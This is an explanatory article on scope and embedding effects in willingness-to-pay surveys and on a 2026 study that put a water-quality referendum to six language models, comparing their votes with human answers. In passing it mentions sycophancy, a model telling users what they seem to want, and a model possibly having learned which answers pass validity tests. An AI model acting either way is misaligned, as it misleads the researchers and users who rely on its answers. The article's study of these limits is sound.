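# Language models as simulated respondents in willingness-to-pay surveys: scope and embedding effects

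## What scope and embedding effects are, and what people do

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a person says they would give up to obtain a good or an improvement. When a good has no market price, such as a clean lake or a flock of wild birds, economists often estimate WTP by contingent valuation. They describe a programme in a survey and ask respondents what they would pay for it or how they would vote at a stated cost. Governments use the results to weigh policies and to claim damages from polluters. In the last few years, researchers have also put such questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to see whether the models' answers can substitute for people's. People's answers are an awkward benchmark because they often hardly change when the good becomes ten or a hundred times larger.

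The standard example comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), in which Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers at two Atlanta-area malls what they would pay for covers over waste-oil holding ponds, where migrating waterfowl land and die. Each shopper received, at random, one of three versions of the questionnaire, in which the covers would prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths a year. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively, and the median was $25 for all three versions.

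Those figures leave out 29 per cent of the 1,205 questionnaires, mostly because people gave no number or wrote zero in protest at the question. Exxon paid for the research while it faced damage claims over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and it stood to benefit from a finding that such surveys fail. William Desvousges nevertheless recalled in a preface to the 2010 edition that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

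Scope elasticity turns the result into one number: the percentage change in WTP for a one per cent change in the amount of the good. Between two amounts it is the log of the ratio of the answers divided by the log of the ratio of the amounts. For the smallest and largest numbers of birds,

ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000) = 0.095 / 4.605 ≈ 0.02.

An elasticity of zero would mean that the price people would pay did not change with the number of birds, and an elasticity of one would mean that it rose in proportion. At 0.02, doubling the number of birds adds a little over one per cent to the price. If answers had been proportional, the price would have risen from $80 to $8,000 for 100 times as many birds.

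### Scope tests, embedding and adding up

A scope test checks whether stated WTP rises when more of the good is on offer. The bird study used an external test, in which different groups see different amounts. In an internal test, the same respondent sees several amounts, and people nearly always pass. Critics say respondents who see two quantities side by side will put a higher price on the larger one just to look consistent. Comparison does change answers, but respondents can still consider what each increase would do. In one survey, people valued three successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake in California. They valued the last rise much less than the others because it would topple many of the lake's famous rock towers.

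The embedding effect takes two forms. People may value a good alone about as highly as the larger package that contains it, or value it much less as part of that package than alone. Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, found both in a telephone survey of the Vancouver area. One group valued a broad package of environmental services (wilderness, wildlife, parks, air and water quality, preparation for disasters and more), then said how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that share to rescue equipment and personnel. A second group began with disaster preparedness, and a third was asked only about rescue equipment and personnel.

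| Good | Began with the whole package (66 people) | Began with disaster preparedness (78) | Heard only about rescue (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | mean $136, median $50 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | mean $29, median $10 | mean $152, median $50 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | mean $14, median $1 | mean $75, median $16 | mean $123, median $25 |

In Kahneman and Knetsch's study, people first offered $136, $152 and $123 for three goods, even though each good was narrower than the one before. They valued rescue equipment at $123 when asked about it alone, but at $14 when it was part of a larger package. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that a stated value for a public good is arbitrary, since it depends on how much else the interviewer includes with it.

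Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, finds the same table mostly consistent with ordinary economics. Someone who has already bought a large package has less money left and less need of any one item in it, so the fall from $123 to $14 is in the direction theory predicts. The median also falls, as expected, from $50 for disaster preparedness to $25 for rescue alone. Carson argues that values barely changed between the whole package and disaster preparedness because people who heard the short list had little reason to think it contained everything in the long description that the others heard. Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, counts the sums each group named first as failed scope tests. Bishop accepts that theory allows the drop inside a package, but notes that a fall from $152 to $29 for disaster preparedness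 may be hard to believe. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the table can't support much firmer conclusions.

The adding-up test is stricter. It checks whether the value of one part, plus the value of the second part once people already have the first, equals the value of the whole. Suppose a survey asks separate groups about two polluted lakes:

| Question | Answers that pass | Answers that fail |
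|---|---|---|
| Clean the first lake | $30 | $30 |
| Clean the second lake, the first being clean already | $3 | $28 |
| Clean both lakes | $33 | $33 |

Given enough respondents, both sets of answers pass an ordinary scope test, and both have the same low elasticity of about 0.14. In the passing set, people really care little about a second clean lake. In the failing set, they would pay $28 for it when asked about it directly, but add only $3 when it is part of a bundle. Only the middle question lets researchers distinguish respondents who have had enough from those who aren't attending to quantity.

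The test has weaknesses. The sum should be exact only if people have already paid for the first lake when they value the second, or if the amounts are too small for that to matter. Carson objects that tests of the *size* of a response require strong extra assumptions about preferences. The test also needs more groups and costs more than a plain scope test, and few teams run it. Desvousges, Mathews and Train ran one on river and lake quality in 2015, and the argument over it went on for years. Whitehead (2024) concedes one mistake in an earlier comment on their paper, says that correcting it changes none of the conclusions, and rejects eleven other alleged mistakes.

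### How large a response is enough

In economic theory, if more of a good is better, a person should be willing to pay at least as much for a larger amount of it. The payment need not double when the quantity doubles, because extra units usually matter less than the first ones and spending more on one good leaves less money for others. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, cite a study of giant panda conservation in which people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares of habitat and practically nothing for one more hectare at 200.

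Theory does not supply a cut-off, because Amiran and Hagen, whose 2010 paper Lopes and Kipperberg discuss, proved that well-behaved preferences can produce an arbitrarily small response to scope. Roughly, this can happen when a person would give up only a limited amount of other consumption for the environment, however much of it they got in return. So an elasticity of 0.02 does not by itself contradict the axioms. To call it too low, one has to argue that it is implausible for anyone to stop caring about additional birds beyond 2,000.

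The official guidance also came to rely on plausibility. In 1993 a panel of economists and survey researchers convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recommended scope tests for surveys of this kind. A year later some of its members explained that the surveys to distrust were those whose estimates were "implausibly unresponsive to the scope of the insult", where "insult" means the environmental damage. They had not meant a bare test of statistical significance, because any difference will pass one in a large enough sample.

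Burrows and colleagues have since suggested elasticities of 0.2 or 0.5 as thresholds for an adequate response. Others accept any elasticity reliably above zero, and Lopes and Kipperberg settle on 0.2 while saying that the field has no consensus. The elasticity in the bird study is far below both 0.2 and 0.5.

### The dispute over the human evidence

Carson listed more than 30 split-sample (external) tests in which, unlike in the bird study, WTP differed with scope. The OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, reports 31 studies in which WTP differed with scope and 4 in which it did not. Carson also argues that the failures cluster, as one would expect, in studies with small samples, vague descriptions, or telephone or shopping-mall interviews that give people little reason to concentrate.

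This list refutes the claim that people never respond to scope, which some of the method's critics came close to making. It is much weaker evidence of how strongly they respond, because a study qualifies if it contains a difference that is significant at the 10 per cent level. In one of the listed surveys, people valued saving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than saving three quarters of them. Two other entries are reanalyses of critics' own data.

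One of the reanalysed data sets comes from Schkade and Payne, who gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people and had them think aloud as they answered. The raw means were $84, $62 and $122. Carson shows that dropping the two highest answers leaves rising means of $54, $62 and $88, and that a regression on the logged answers finds a significant trend. The elasticity of the trimmed means is only about 0.11, however, so the study would fail a threshold of 0.2 even though Carson lists it as a success.

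Carson also points out that the questionnaires in the original bird survey described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. If respondents went by these percentages, the figure of 0.02 overstates their insensitivity to scope, because the differences they were shown were slight. Carson still concedes that the study counts as evidence of insensitivity.

Later counts are less favourable than Carson's. *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025) cites a 2017 review by Burrows and colleagues in which 27 of 59 studies failed external scope tests. All 59 concerned non-use values, the worth people place on things they will never visit or use. Chung's own experiment found scope sensitivity. Participants watched a nine-minute presentation about the Amazon, in a headset or on a tablet, and then valued programmes to protect 20 and 50 per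 cent of the rainforest. The elasticities were 0.588 and 0.576. But this was an internal test, since each person valued both programmes, and participants had considerable help comparing them from a satellite view that zoomed to show how much each would cover.

Lopes and Kipperberg's Arctic Norway survey shows that the result of a scope test can depend on the choice of test and on how WTP is estimated. They asked 1,400 members of a Norwegian web panel whether they would accept a stated yearly tax increase to prevent an oil spill in the Lofoten islands. Different people read about different spills, from a small one that would soil 5 kilometres of coast to a very large one that would soil 400. Estimated WTP per household rose with the size of the spill: 1,086, 1,418, 1,639 and 1,869 Norwegian kroner. The estimates for the smallest and largest spills differ clearly (p = 0.002), but the average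 p-value over all six pairs of spills is 0.14, so the survey passes one scope test and fails the other. When Lopes and Kipperberg estimated WTP without assuming a normal distribution, it was flat across the three smaller spills and rose only for the largest.

The headline elasticity for the Norwegians is 0.27, from a formula that divides each change by the midpoint of the range. Over a range this wide, that formula gives higher values than the log formula, which gives about 0.12 on the same data. Both are ordinary methods, so whether the Norwegian elasticity is above the threshold of 0.2 depends on which one is used. The midpoint formula also raises the elasticity for the birds, to about 0.05. Anyone comparing elasticities across studies, or between people and models, has to check which formula produced them.

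### Warm glow and its rivals

Kahneman and Knetsch offered the best-known explanation for flat answers. They argued that people who state a WTP are buying moral satisfaction, or "warm glow", which comes from the act of giving and need not grow with the good achieved. Someone might therefore pay $80 to feel they had helped birds, whether the number helped was 2,000 or 200,000. Bishop thinks this idea explains less than it seems to. In the economic theory that introduced the term, donors who also care about the birds themselves will still pay more to help more birds, so answers are flat only if most people care about nothing but the act of giving. Embedding also occurs when people buy ordinary goods for themselves. In one laboratory experiment, people paid real money for bundles of orange juice, pens and a disposable camera. Their valuations showed embedding when they kept the goods, but not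 when the bundles went to charity, where warm glow should be strongest. This is only one experiment, but its result is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Whether a simulation could test warm glow at all is a harder question.

The rival explanations are more mundane. Lopes and Kipperberg list thirteen explanations, including budget limits. Households may set aside a small sum for the environment, so they have no more to give to a bigger programme once it is spent. In the Lofoten data, however, allowing for income made no difference to the response to scope. Diminishing value is another explanation, and it is somewhat plausible for Lofoten because a famous coastline may seem ruined after any spill. There is decent evidence for a third, poor survey design. Carson describes a pilot survey about toxins in sport fish that found no difference between a partial and a complete information programme,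 but did find one after the researchers rewrote the survey more clearly.

In the Norwegian survey, disbelief in the programme is the explanation with the best direct evidence. The questionnaire stated that without new measures the spill would certainly happen within ten years, but on average respondents gave the small spill a 54 per cent chance and the very large one 27 per cent. Those who read about the very large spill were therefore pricing protection against an event they thought half as likely as the small one. After Lopes and Kipperberg adjusted for these beliefs, the elasticity between the smallest and largest spills rose from 0.27 to 0.41.

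### How a model becomes a respondent

The general proposal to run economic experiments on language models came from John Horton, an economist at MIT, in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023). Economists have long reasoned with an imaginary person, *Homo economicus*, to whom they assign preferences, information and a budget. Horton suggested doing the same with a model, under the name *Homo silicus*, and recording its answers. Horton's trials included old survey questions, such as whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. Horton mainly intended the method for piloting, where researchers try many versions of an experiment cheaply on a model and then run the interesting ones with people.

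To simulate a respondent, a researcher writes a prompt with the description of the programme, the question and usually an instruction to reply with a dollar amount. Many researchers add a persona, a description of a person for the model to answer as, such as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio with a household income of $60,000 and no interest in birdwatching. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Each answer is called a draw. Sending the same prompt again gives another draw, often with a different dollar amount. Researchers can reduce the randomness, and at the lowest setting the draws are nearly identical.

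The prompt also sets the model's role, and papers do not always make clear which role they chose. The model may answer as itself ("how much would you pay?"), which is odd because it has no income and nothing to give up. It may answer as a described person, which is closest to a survey. Or it may act as an adviser and recommend what a household or a fund should spend. If the amount does not change with the number of birds, it is bad advice when the model is acting as an adviser, but it may be an accurate imitation when the model is answering as an Atlanta shopper.

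The distinction between external and internal tests also applies to language models. If each amount of the good is presented in a fresh conversation, the model has no memory of the others and the test is external. If one prompt lists several amounts, the test is internal. A researcher can also give the same persona each amount in separate conversations, with nothing carried over between them, which is impossible in a survey of people.

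Repeated draws cannot turn a model into a sample of people. Suppose a model answers $50 with probability 0.6 and $100 with probability 0.4. Ten thousand draws will average about $70, with a standard error of about 25 cents. If the answers came from ten thousand randomly chosen people, that would be a precise estimate of what the population would say. With the model, the researcher has only measured those two probabilities very well. The model's answers vary because the software chooses words at random, not because of the differences in income, tastes and beliefs that make people's answers vary.

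Personas add some variety, but every answer still comes from one model. If its training leads it to overvalue ducks, it may do so for every persona, and extra draws will not average the error away. With enough draws, even the difference between mean answers of $80 and $81 will be statistically significant, so the size of the elasticity matters far more than the p-value. A researcher learns more from trying other models and wordings than from another thousand draws from the same prompt.

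### Likeness and coherence

Simulated answers can be judged by two separate standards. The first is human likeness, which means that the model gives the answers people give to the same question. The second is economic coherence, which means that WTP rises by a plausible amount as the amount of the good increases, and that WTP for the parts adds up to WTP for the whole.

Suppose a model's mean answers to the bird questions are $80, $78 and $88. These equal the human averages and have the same elasticity of 0.02, so the model simulates the shoppers very well on average, but it fails both of the proposed numerical thresholds. A second model with means of $20, $40 and $80 has an elasticity of 0.30, which clears the lower threshold, but it would be a poor predictor of what shoppers in Atlanta would have said. A good simulation must also match the spread of answers. The shoppers' answers ranged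 from $0 to $1,550, and a model that returned $80 on every draw would reproduce almost nothing of that distribution except its mean.

Human-like answers can also vary with scope. Chung's participants, who saw both Amazon programmes, gave answers with an elasticity of nearly 0.6. A model that valued protecting a fifth of the forest at $40 and half of it at $41 would neither resemble these participants nor satisfy an economist. A model that answered $40 and $68 would match their response to scope and be adequate by either threshold.

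## A water-quality referendum put to six models

In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) come closest to a full scope test on language models. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI a referendum on paying for cleaner rivers that American households had already voted on in a survey. The survey varied both how clean the water would become and how large an area would improve, so the models' responses to each kind of scope can be compared with human answers.

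### The survey people answered

The human answers come from *Valuing improvements in the ecological integrity of local and regional waters* (Vossler, Dolph, Kling and colleagues, 2023). The team surveyed households across the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers, using a six-level scale of water quality from Level 1 (a natural state) to Level 6 (extreme degradation). They placed each area on the scale using records of fish and small water animals from more than 19,000 sites. *Valuing Water Quality Improvements in Midwestern Ecosystems*, the final report by Keiser, Kling and colleagues to the US Environmental Protection Agency, put 42 per cent of the land at Level 3 and 49 per cent at Level 4.

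The 2,000 households came from a randomly recruited panel. They saw an illustrated card for each level, with icons for swimming, wading, fishing and boating, and maps of the rivers before and after each programme. Each respondent then voted in several referendums, which offered different improvements in different places in exchange for a yearly tax. The tax ranged from $20 to $750 a year for five years (Barncard, 2023, *Clearer picture of watershed quality helps people put dollar values on improvements*).

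Vossler and colleagues found that people would pay about twice as much to improve their home watershed as to improve a distant one. Extending a local programme beyond the home watershed did not increase what a household would pay. But people did respond to area at a smaller scale. Keiser and colleagues report that households would pay about $150 a year for a one-level improvement in a small area around their home, and over $315 for the same improvement across the larger watershed containing that area.

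### The version for the models

Alexander and Kling reproduced the survey's descriptions of the levels, its table summarising each programme and its referendum question. They used three improvements:

- A one-level improvement raises every area by one level.
- "Minimum Level 3" brings every area that is worse than Level 3 up to Level 3.
- "Minimum Level 2" brings every area that is worse than Level 2 up to Level 2, so it achieves everything that minimum Level 3 does and more.

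There were nine scenarios, because each of the three improvements could take place in the household's local watershed, in a distant watershed of the same size, or across the full study region, which contains the home and is roughly 25 times larger than either watershed.

Alexander and Kling prompted each model to advise a four-person household with a stated income. The model could reason at any length but had to finish with a Yes or No vote. They posed each of the nine scenarios to six models at ten yearly taxes from $20 to $3,000 and three household incomes ($35,000, $75,000 and $200,000). Ten independent draws for each combination gave 16,200 votes, two of which were unreadable. Because each vote was an independent draw, this was an external scope test. The human survey was closer to an internal one, because each respondent voted on several programmes.

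Three of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Terra) and three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5). Alexander and Kling began with exploratory runs of the two watersheds at the $75,000 income on 19 and 20 September 2026. They recorded their predictions for the income and full-region tests before running everything else a week later.

### Reading a price from yes and no votes

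A referendum vote shows only whether the respondent accepts one particular tax, not the most they would pay, so researchers raise the tax and watch the share of yes votes fall. Alexander and Kling's main measure of WTP is the first tax at which fewer than half the votes are yes. A model that votes yes nine times out of ten at $500, six times at $1,000 and four times at $1,500 therefore has a WTP of $1,500.

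Sometimes at least half the votes are still yes at $3,000. WTP is then known only to be above $3,000, and statisticians call such a value censored. Alexander and Kling don't score comparisons between two censored values, because either could be larger.

Their other measure fits a smooth curve, called a logit, to all the votes at once:

Pr(yes at tax t) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(α − βt))].

Here α sets how strongly the votes lean towards yes when the programme is free, and β sets how quickly that support falls as the tax rises. The probability is one half when α − βt = 0, or t = α/β, so α/β is the estimate of WTP. For example, if α = 3 and β = 0.002, the estimate is $1,500. Because the curve is symmetric, α/β is both the median and the mean. If the votes barely respond to the tax, β is close to zero and α/β is enormous or meaningless.

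When the formula gives a yes share of one half in a survey of people, it means that half the households would accept the tax, but here it means that a model's advice to one imaginary household is yes half the time.

### How to judge an answer nobody can check

Nobody knows the true value of a cleaner Ohio River to a household or to a model. Economists have argued for decades over whether surveys can measure such values. In 2012, according to the OECD chapter, the economist Jerry Hausman called contingent valuation "hopeless" and said that respondents invent their answers on the spot. Kling was among those who replied. The long debate produced a set of checks, called validity tests, for judging answers without knowing the right one. Alexander and Kling propose using the same checks on language models.

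The most useful criterion is theoretical validity, which means that answers move as theory predicts. Support should fall as the tax rises, and WTP should respond to scope and income. Convergent validity means that different ways of measuring the same value agree, such as when respondents vote and then state a maximum payment. Content validity requires the question to describe the good, the payment and the decision clearly. A model may also recognise the survey, so Alexander and Kling withheld the published name of the six-level scale, which the human respondents had not seen either.

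Researchers can easily check whether a model's answers are reliable by asking the same question many times and seeing whether the answers stay the same. But the company behind the model may replace it with another version, so a result may not hold a few months later.

The remaining checks assume a respondent with something to lose. Criterion validity compares stated values with real payments, which a model never makes. Incentive compatibility is whether the format rewards truthful answers. According to Alexander and Kling, its nearest equivalent for models is sycophancy, the tendency to give users the answer they seem to want. Consequentiality is whether respondents believe the survey matters, which corresponds to whether a model behaves differently when it treats the stakes as real. Alexander and Kling tested none of these, so their results bear mostly on theoretical and convergent validity.

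### Models that vote yes at any price

Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round draws, including those in which a household earning $75,000 would pay $3,000 a year for five years, or $15,000 in total, to improve a watershed where it does not live. GPT-4o mini voted yes nearly as often, including 87 per cent of the time when the cost was $3,000 a year. Neither model yields a usable estimate of WTP in most scenarios.

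Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o were sensitive to the tax when the watershed was distant, but voted yes at almost any price when it was the household's own. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the two newest of the six models, produced clear demand curves for both watersheds. At $3,000, their yes votes across the two watersheds fell to zero and 8 per cent respectively. Alexander and Kling note that the models divide by generation and size, not by developer.

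The nested test checks whether the minimum Level 2 programme is worth at least as much as the smaller minimum Level 3 programme inside it. Across all six models there was one violation, by Haiku at the lowest income, and it was small enough to be noise. However, a model that answers yes at every price would also pass. At an income of $75,000, Haiku would pay more than $3,000 for minimum Level 3 in either watershed and more than $3,000 for minimum Level 2, so the two values can't be compared. Alexander and Kling therefore treat the scope tests as uninformative for models whose demand doesn't fall with price.

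Even for models with proper demand curves, the test is lenient because it requires only that the larger programme not be valued below the smaller one. A model that valued minimum Level 3 at $1,000 and minimum Level 2 at either $1,000 or $1,001 would pass. The nested test can therefore detect an outright contradiction, but not the weak response to scope that made the bird survey famous.

The spatial tests were harder. One checks whether a distant watershed is valued less than the local one. Alexander and Kling could score 33 of the 54 possible comparisons, and the models passed all 33. The other checks whether the full region is valued at least as much as the local watershed inside it. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every scored comparison, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o priced the region below the local watershed in five of eight comparisons.

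Five failures in eight comparisons is weaker evidence than it seems, because the design allows 18 such comparisons for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and censoring removed more than half of them. When Alexander and Kling rescored the votes with the logit, one failure was statistically significant. At an income of $35,000, Sonnet 4.5's estimated willingness to pay for minimum Level 3 was $919 for the region and $1,620 for the local watershed. GPT-4o's failures were not significant. The logit also shows a reversal for Sonnet 5 at $75,000 that the simpler rule had not counted as a failure, but it was not significant either. The ladder has only ten taxes, so two different values can easily fall on the same rung, and a tie counts as a pass.

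### How much more for cleaner water

Whether a model passes or fails shows little about how closely its response resembles people's, so the size of the response is also needed. The appendix to Alexander and Kling's paper lists logit estimates for the models at $75,000 beside the human means from Vossler and colleagues. The ratios below, which Alexander and Kling do not compute, divide their estimate for minimum Level 2 by their estimate for minimum Level 3. This section uses ratios because the six levels are ranked categories rather than quantities, so an elasticity would have no meaning.

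| Value of minimum Level 2 ÷ value of minimum Level 3 | Local watershed | Distant watershed | Full region |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.27 | 2.37 | 2.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.48 | 1.34 | 1.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.67† | 1.48 | 1.81† |
| GPT-4o | no estimate | 1.55 | no estimate |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no estimate | 1.35 | no estimate |

In the local watershed, people would pay $492 for the larger programme and $217 for the smaller one, a ratio of 2.27. Sonnet 5's figures are $1,808 and $1,220, a ratio of 1.48. Its increase for the better water is larger than people's in dollars ($588 against $275) but smaller in proportion. If the estimates are independent, each ratio has a standard error of about 0.15, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the ratios.

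A dagger marks a ratio that uses an estimate above the $3,000 top tax. The logit puts Terra's value for minimum Level 2 at $3,156 in both the local watershed and the full region, which is an extrapolation beyond any tax Terra voted on. Its ratio of 2.67 therefore shouldn't count as evidence that it responds more strongly than people. For the distant watershed, Terra's values of $801 and $541 are well within the range of taxes tested, and its ratio is 1.48. All four models with usable estimates there have ratios between 1.3 and 1.6, well below the human 2.37.

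The models consistently appear to respond less than people to water quality, but a difference in survey design weakens the comparison. People voted on several programmes and could compare them, which probably strengthened their response to scope, whereas the models judged each programme separately.

The survey team also assigned each human household a baseline from its zip code, whereas the models received the same baseline in every place. Someone whose local water is already at Level 3 gains no local benefit from a programme that guarantees Level 3, and 42 per cent of the land in the region was at that level. This lowers the average human value of minimum Level 3 and so inflates the human ratio.

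The gap disappears when we divide by the one-level improvement instead. In the local watershed, the estimate for minimum Level 2 is 1.56 times the estimate for the one-level improvement among people (492/316) and 1.57 times for Sonnet 5 (1,808/1,155). These two programmes aren't strictly nested, because a one-level improvement would also lift any water already at Level 2 to Level 1, and Alexander and Kling rightly don't use them as a scope test. Still, the match makes it hard to say that Sonnet 5 is generally less sensitive to quality than people are. Terra's results are less orderly. For the distant watershed, its estimate is $925 for the one-level improvement but $801 for minimum Level 2.

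### A region 25 times larger

Area is a quantity, so elasticities are possible here, if only approximate ones. For the one-level improvement, people would pay $316 in the local watershed and $300 across the full region:

ln(300/316) / ln(25) = −0.052 / 3.219 ≈ −0.02.

The same calculation for Sonnet 5, whose estimate rises from $1,155 to $1,463, gives 0.07. Alexander and Kling's paper does not report these elasticities either, but they can be calculated from its appendix.

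| Elasticity from local watershed to full region | One-level improvement | Minimum Level 2 | Minimum Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.07 | 0.00† | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.07† | no estimate | −0.03 |

In the one-level column, the newer models look slightly more responsive than people. But Sonnet 5's other two elasticities are negative, and the average of all three is roughly zero. Terra's 0.12 for minimum Level 3 is the highest in the table but still below the 0.2 that Lopes and Kipperberg treat as adequate. Sonnet 5 therefore reproduces the human pattern on area fairly well, because neither its answers nor people's depend much on the land in the other 24 watersheds.

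The human averages would not pass the spatial test cleanly either. For all three improvements, the mean for the full region is slightly lower than the mean for the local watershed inside it. Each difference is about the size of its standard error or smaller, so people would probably pay the same for both. GPT-4o therefore gives an answer similar to the human one when it fails the coherence test by pricing the region a little below the local watershed.

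People would pay $165 to improve one distant watershed by one level when they vote on it alone, but nothing extra to add about 24 such watersheds to the local programme. Paying nothing extra would be reasonable if they cared only about the rivers near their home, but the $165 suggests that they also value distant ones. The models' willingness to pay does rise when the distant watersheds are added. For Sonnet 5, it is $462 for one distant watershed alone and rises by $308 when all of them are added to the local programme. For Terra, the figures are $925 and $443. These comparisons are not a proper adding-up test, which would require a value for the distant watershed once the household had already paid for its own. The pattern still resembles the embedding effect, most clearly in people and to a lesser degree in the models.

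Evidence suggests that this flatness comes partly from the survey method. In a related experiment, Keiser and colleagues gave some respondents an information script designed to discourage untruthful answers when people vote on several programmes in a row. Spatial scale had a plausible effect on WTP only among respondents who received the script. Another human survey, *Measuring Benefits from Spatially-Explicit Surface Water Quality Improvements*, found no evidence that WTP levels off as a programme covers more miles of stream. A model that ignores area therefore resembles respondents in one survey but might not resemble those in another.

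### Votes against stated maximums

Before the referendum, Alexander and Kling used an open-ended question to ask the four older models the most a household earning $100,000 should pay in each of the same nine scenarios. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 a year, and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200. Yet in the referendum, both models voted for a $3,000 tax almost every time, even though the household earned only $75,000. A person who answered this inconsistently would seem to have misunderstood one of the questions.

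The open-ended answers were also unstable. Letting the models reason before giving a figure, instead of replying with only a dollar amount, raised Haiku's answers 2.8-fold and GPT-4o's 2.3-fold. Haiku's increase was larger than the increase in people's answers between minimum Level 3 and minimum Level 2.

People's answers also depend on the question format, but careful design can remove much of the difference. Keiser and colleagues ran real-money votes on tree planting for water quality, and different formats gave statistically equivalent WTP as long as the rules rewarded truthful answers. A model has no money at stake, so a researcher cannot fix the disagreement in the same way. Anyone who wants a WTP estimate from Haiku has to choose between about $1,000 and over $3,000, with no basis in the data for preferring either.

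Alexander and Kling did not put the open-ended question to Sonnet 5 or Terra, the two models with the best referendum results, so it is unknown whether either would contradict itself as badly as the models that were asked it.

### Prices several times higher than people's

At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's estimates average about four times the human means and Terra's about six times. Differences in set-up may explain some of the gap. The human means are in 2021 dollars and cover households of all sizes and incomes, while the models always advised a family of four. People never saw a tax above $750, but that limit is unlikely to explain much because all their means are below $500.

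Other researchers have found high environmental valuations with different methods. Jaung's *Does artificial intelligence care about nature more than we do?* compares three open models (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) with human respondents, using choice experiments from 21 countries. In a choice experiment, respondents pick between options that differ in features and cost, and researchers infer WTP from the picks. WTP for environmental goods was higher for the models than for the human respondents, and the gap was widest in Western countries.

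In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models questions from a German survey of environmental attitudes. Nineteen scored above the average German both on emotional concern for the environment and on their views about environmental problems. But when asked what emitting a tonne of CO2 should cost, most models gave between €50 and €200, below the €300 in damage that the German Environment Agency calculates. WTP correlated only weakly with the other measures, so a model that agrees with environmentalist statements will not necessarily put a high price on the environment.

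Kunkel and colleagues are right to be cautious about their WTP results. When they asked how much to invest in preserving ecosystems, the same model's answer could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question specified billions or trillions.

Models do not overvalue everything. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with a cross-section of Americans. Both read pairs of life stories and picked the life they would rather have. The model's valuations of several attributes were similar to people's. That study differs from the water referendum in the good being valued, the question format and the model's role, so it cannot show which of these causes the inflated prices.

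A researcher could correct prices that are four times too high by dividing them by four, but no single factor would correct Sonnet 5's and Terra's exaggerated response to income. WTP never fell as income rose in any of Alexander and Kling's 69 scored comparisons, so the models pass a test of the effect's direction. But between $35,000 and $75,000, Sonnet 5's and Terra's income elasticities are between 1.0 and 2.2, while human studies usually find values well below one. Income slightly more than doubles over that interval, so WTP would rise by about 46 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5 and more than fivefold with an elasticity of 2.2. A researcher who simulated a town with these two models would greatly exaggerate the difference in WTP between its rich and poor households.

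### Adviser or respondent

Alexander and Kling cast the model as an adviser because that role makes failures easier to interpret. A person who offers less for a larger programme may just be showing the ordinary limits of human attention, but an adviser who recommends paying less for a policy that delivers strictly more has made a mistake, and a household that follows the advice is worse off. A model in this role should therefore pass scope tests whether or not people do.

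This is a good argument if the aim is to find out whether models give coherent advice. Asking for advice is also realistic, since people do ask chatbots whether a purchase or a ballot measure is worth its cost. But the study is much weaker evidence about simulated respondents, because an adviser gets no warm glow from spending someone else's money and has no reason to imitate a careless voter. If models can reproduce the psychology behind flat answers, a prompt that asks for advice is a poor way to elicit it. The prompt also specifies the household's size and income, but not its politics, whether it enjoys fishing or whether it doubts that the programme would work.

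The adviser role also makes every comparison with the human figures harder to interpret. Sonnet 5's prices might be four times too high because the model overvalues rivers, or because advisers spend a household's money more freely than the household would. Running the same nine scenarios with the model answering as a resident of the Ohio basin could show which, but Alexander and Kling report no such run. Without one, their results show whether a model's valuations are coherent but give only weak evidence of how well it could stand in for a survey panel.

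Alexander and Kling acknowledge that coherence is a limited achievement. A model could pass their tests by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance, without weighing the programme. It may also have learned from the economics literature which answers pass such tests.

### Limits of the experiment

These results come from one survey about one good. With ten draws for each tax, a yes share near one half has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the result at any single tax level is noisy. More draws would be an easy fix. A higher top tax would also help, because so many of the comparisons were censored.

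A harder problem is that Sonnet 5 and Terra were available only under undated names, which let a company change the model without notice. At $75,000, the votes for the two watersheds come from the first round and those for the full region come from the second, a week later. The elasticities of 0.07 for both models therefore depend on the assumption that neither changed in between. Alexander and Kling offer the reassurance that they collected all the votes at $35,000 in the same round, and both models passed the full-region test there for all three improvements.

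Alexander and Kling also did not swap the order of the answers. The prompt always listed No before Yes, so a model that tends to choose the last option would vote yes regardless of the tax. This matters most for Haiku and GPT-4o mini, because that tendency alone could produce their flat demand curves. Kunkel and colleagues had to drop three small language models from their study because the order of the options changed their answers. Alexander and Kling plan to test the reverse order. If Haiku's yes votes then fell as the tax rose, its original 600 yes votes would be evidence of the effect of the question's layout rather than the value of rivers.

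### The bird question itself

No study appears to have given models the original bird questionnaires and compared their answers with those of a new human sample, though this is the obvious experiment. Kahneman and Knetsch's three versions would be just as easy to use, but no study appears to have used them this way either.

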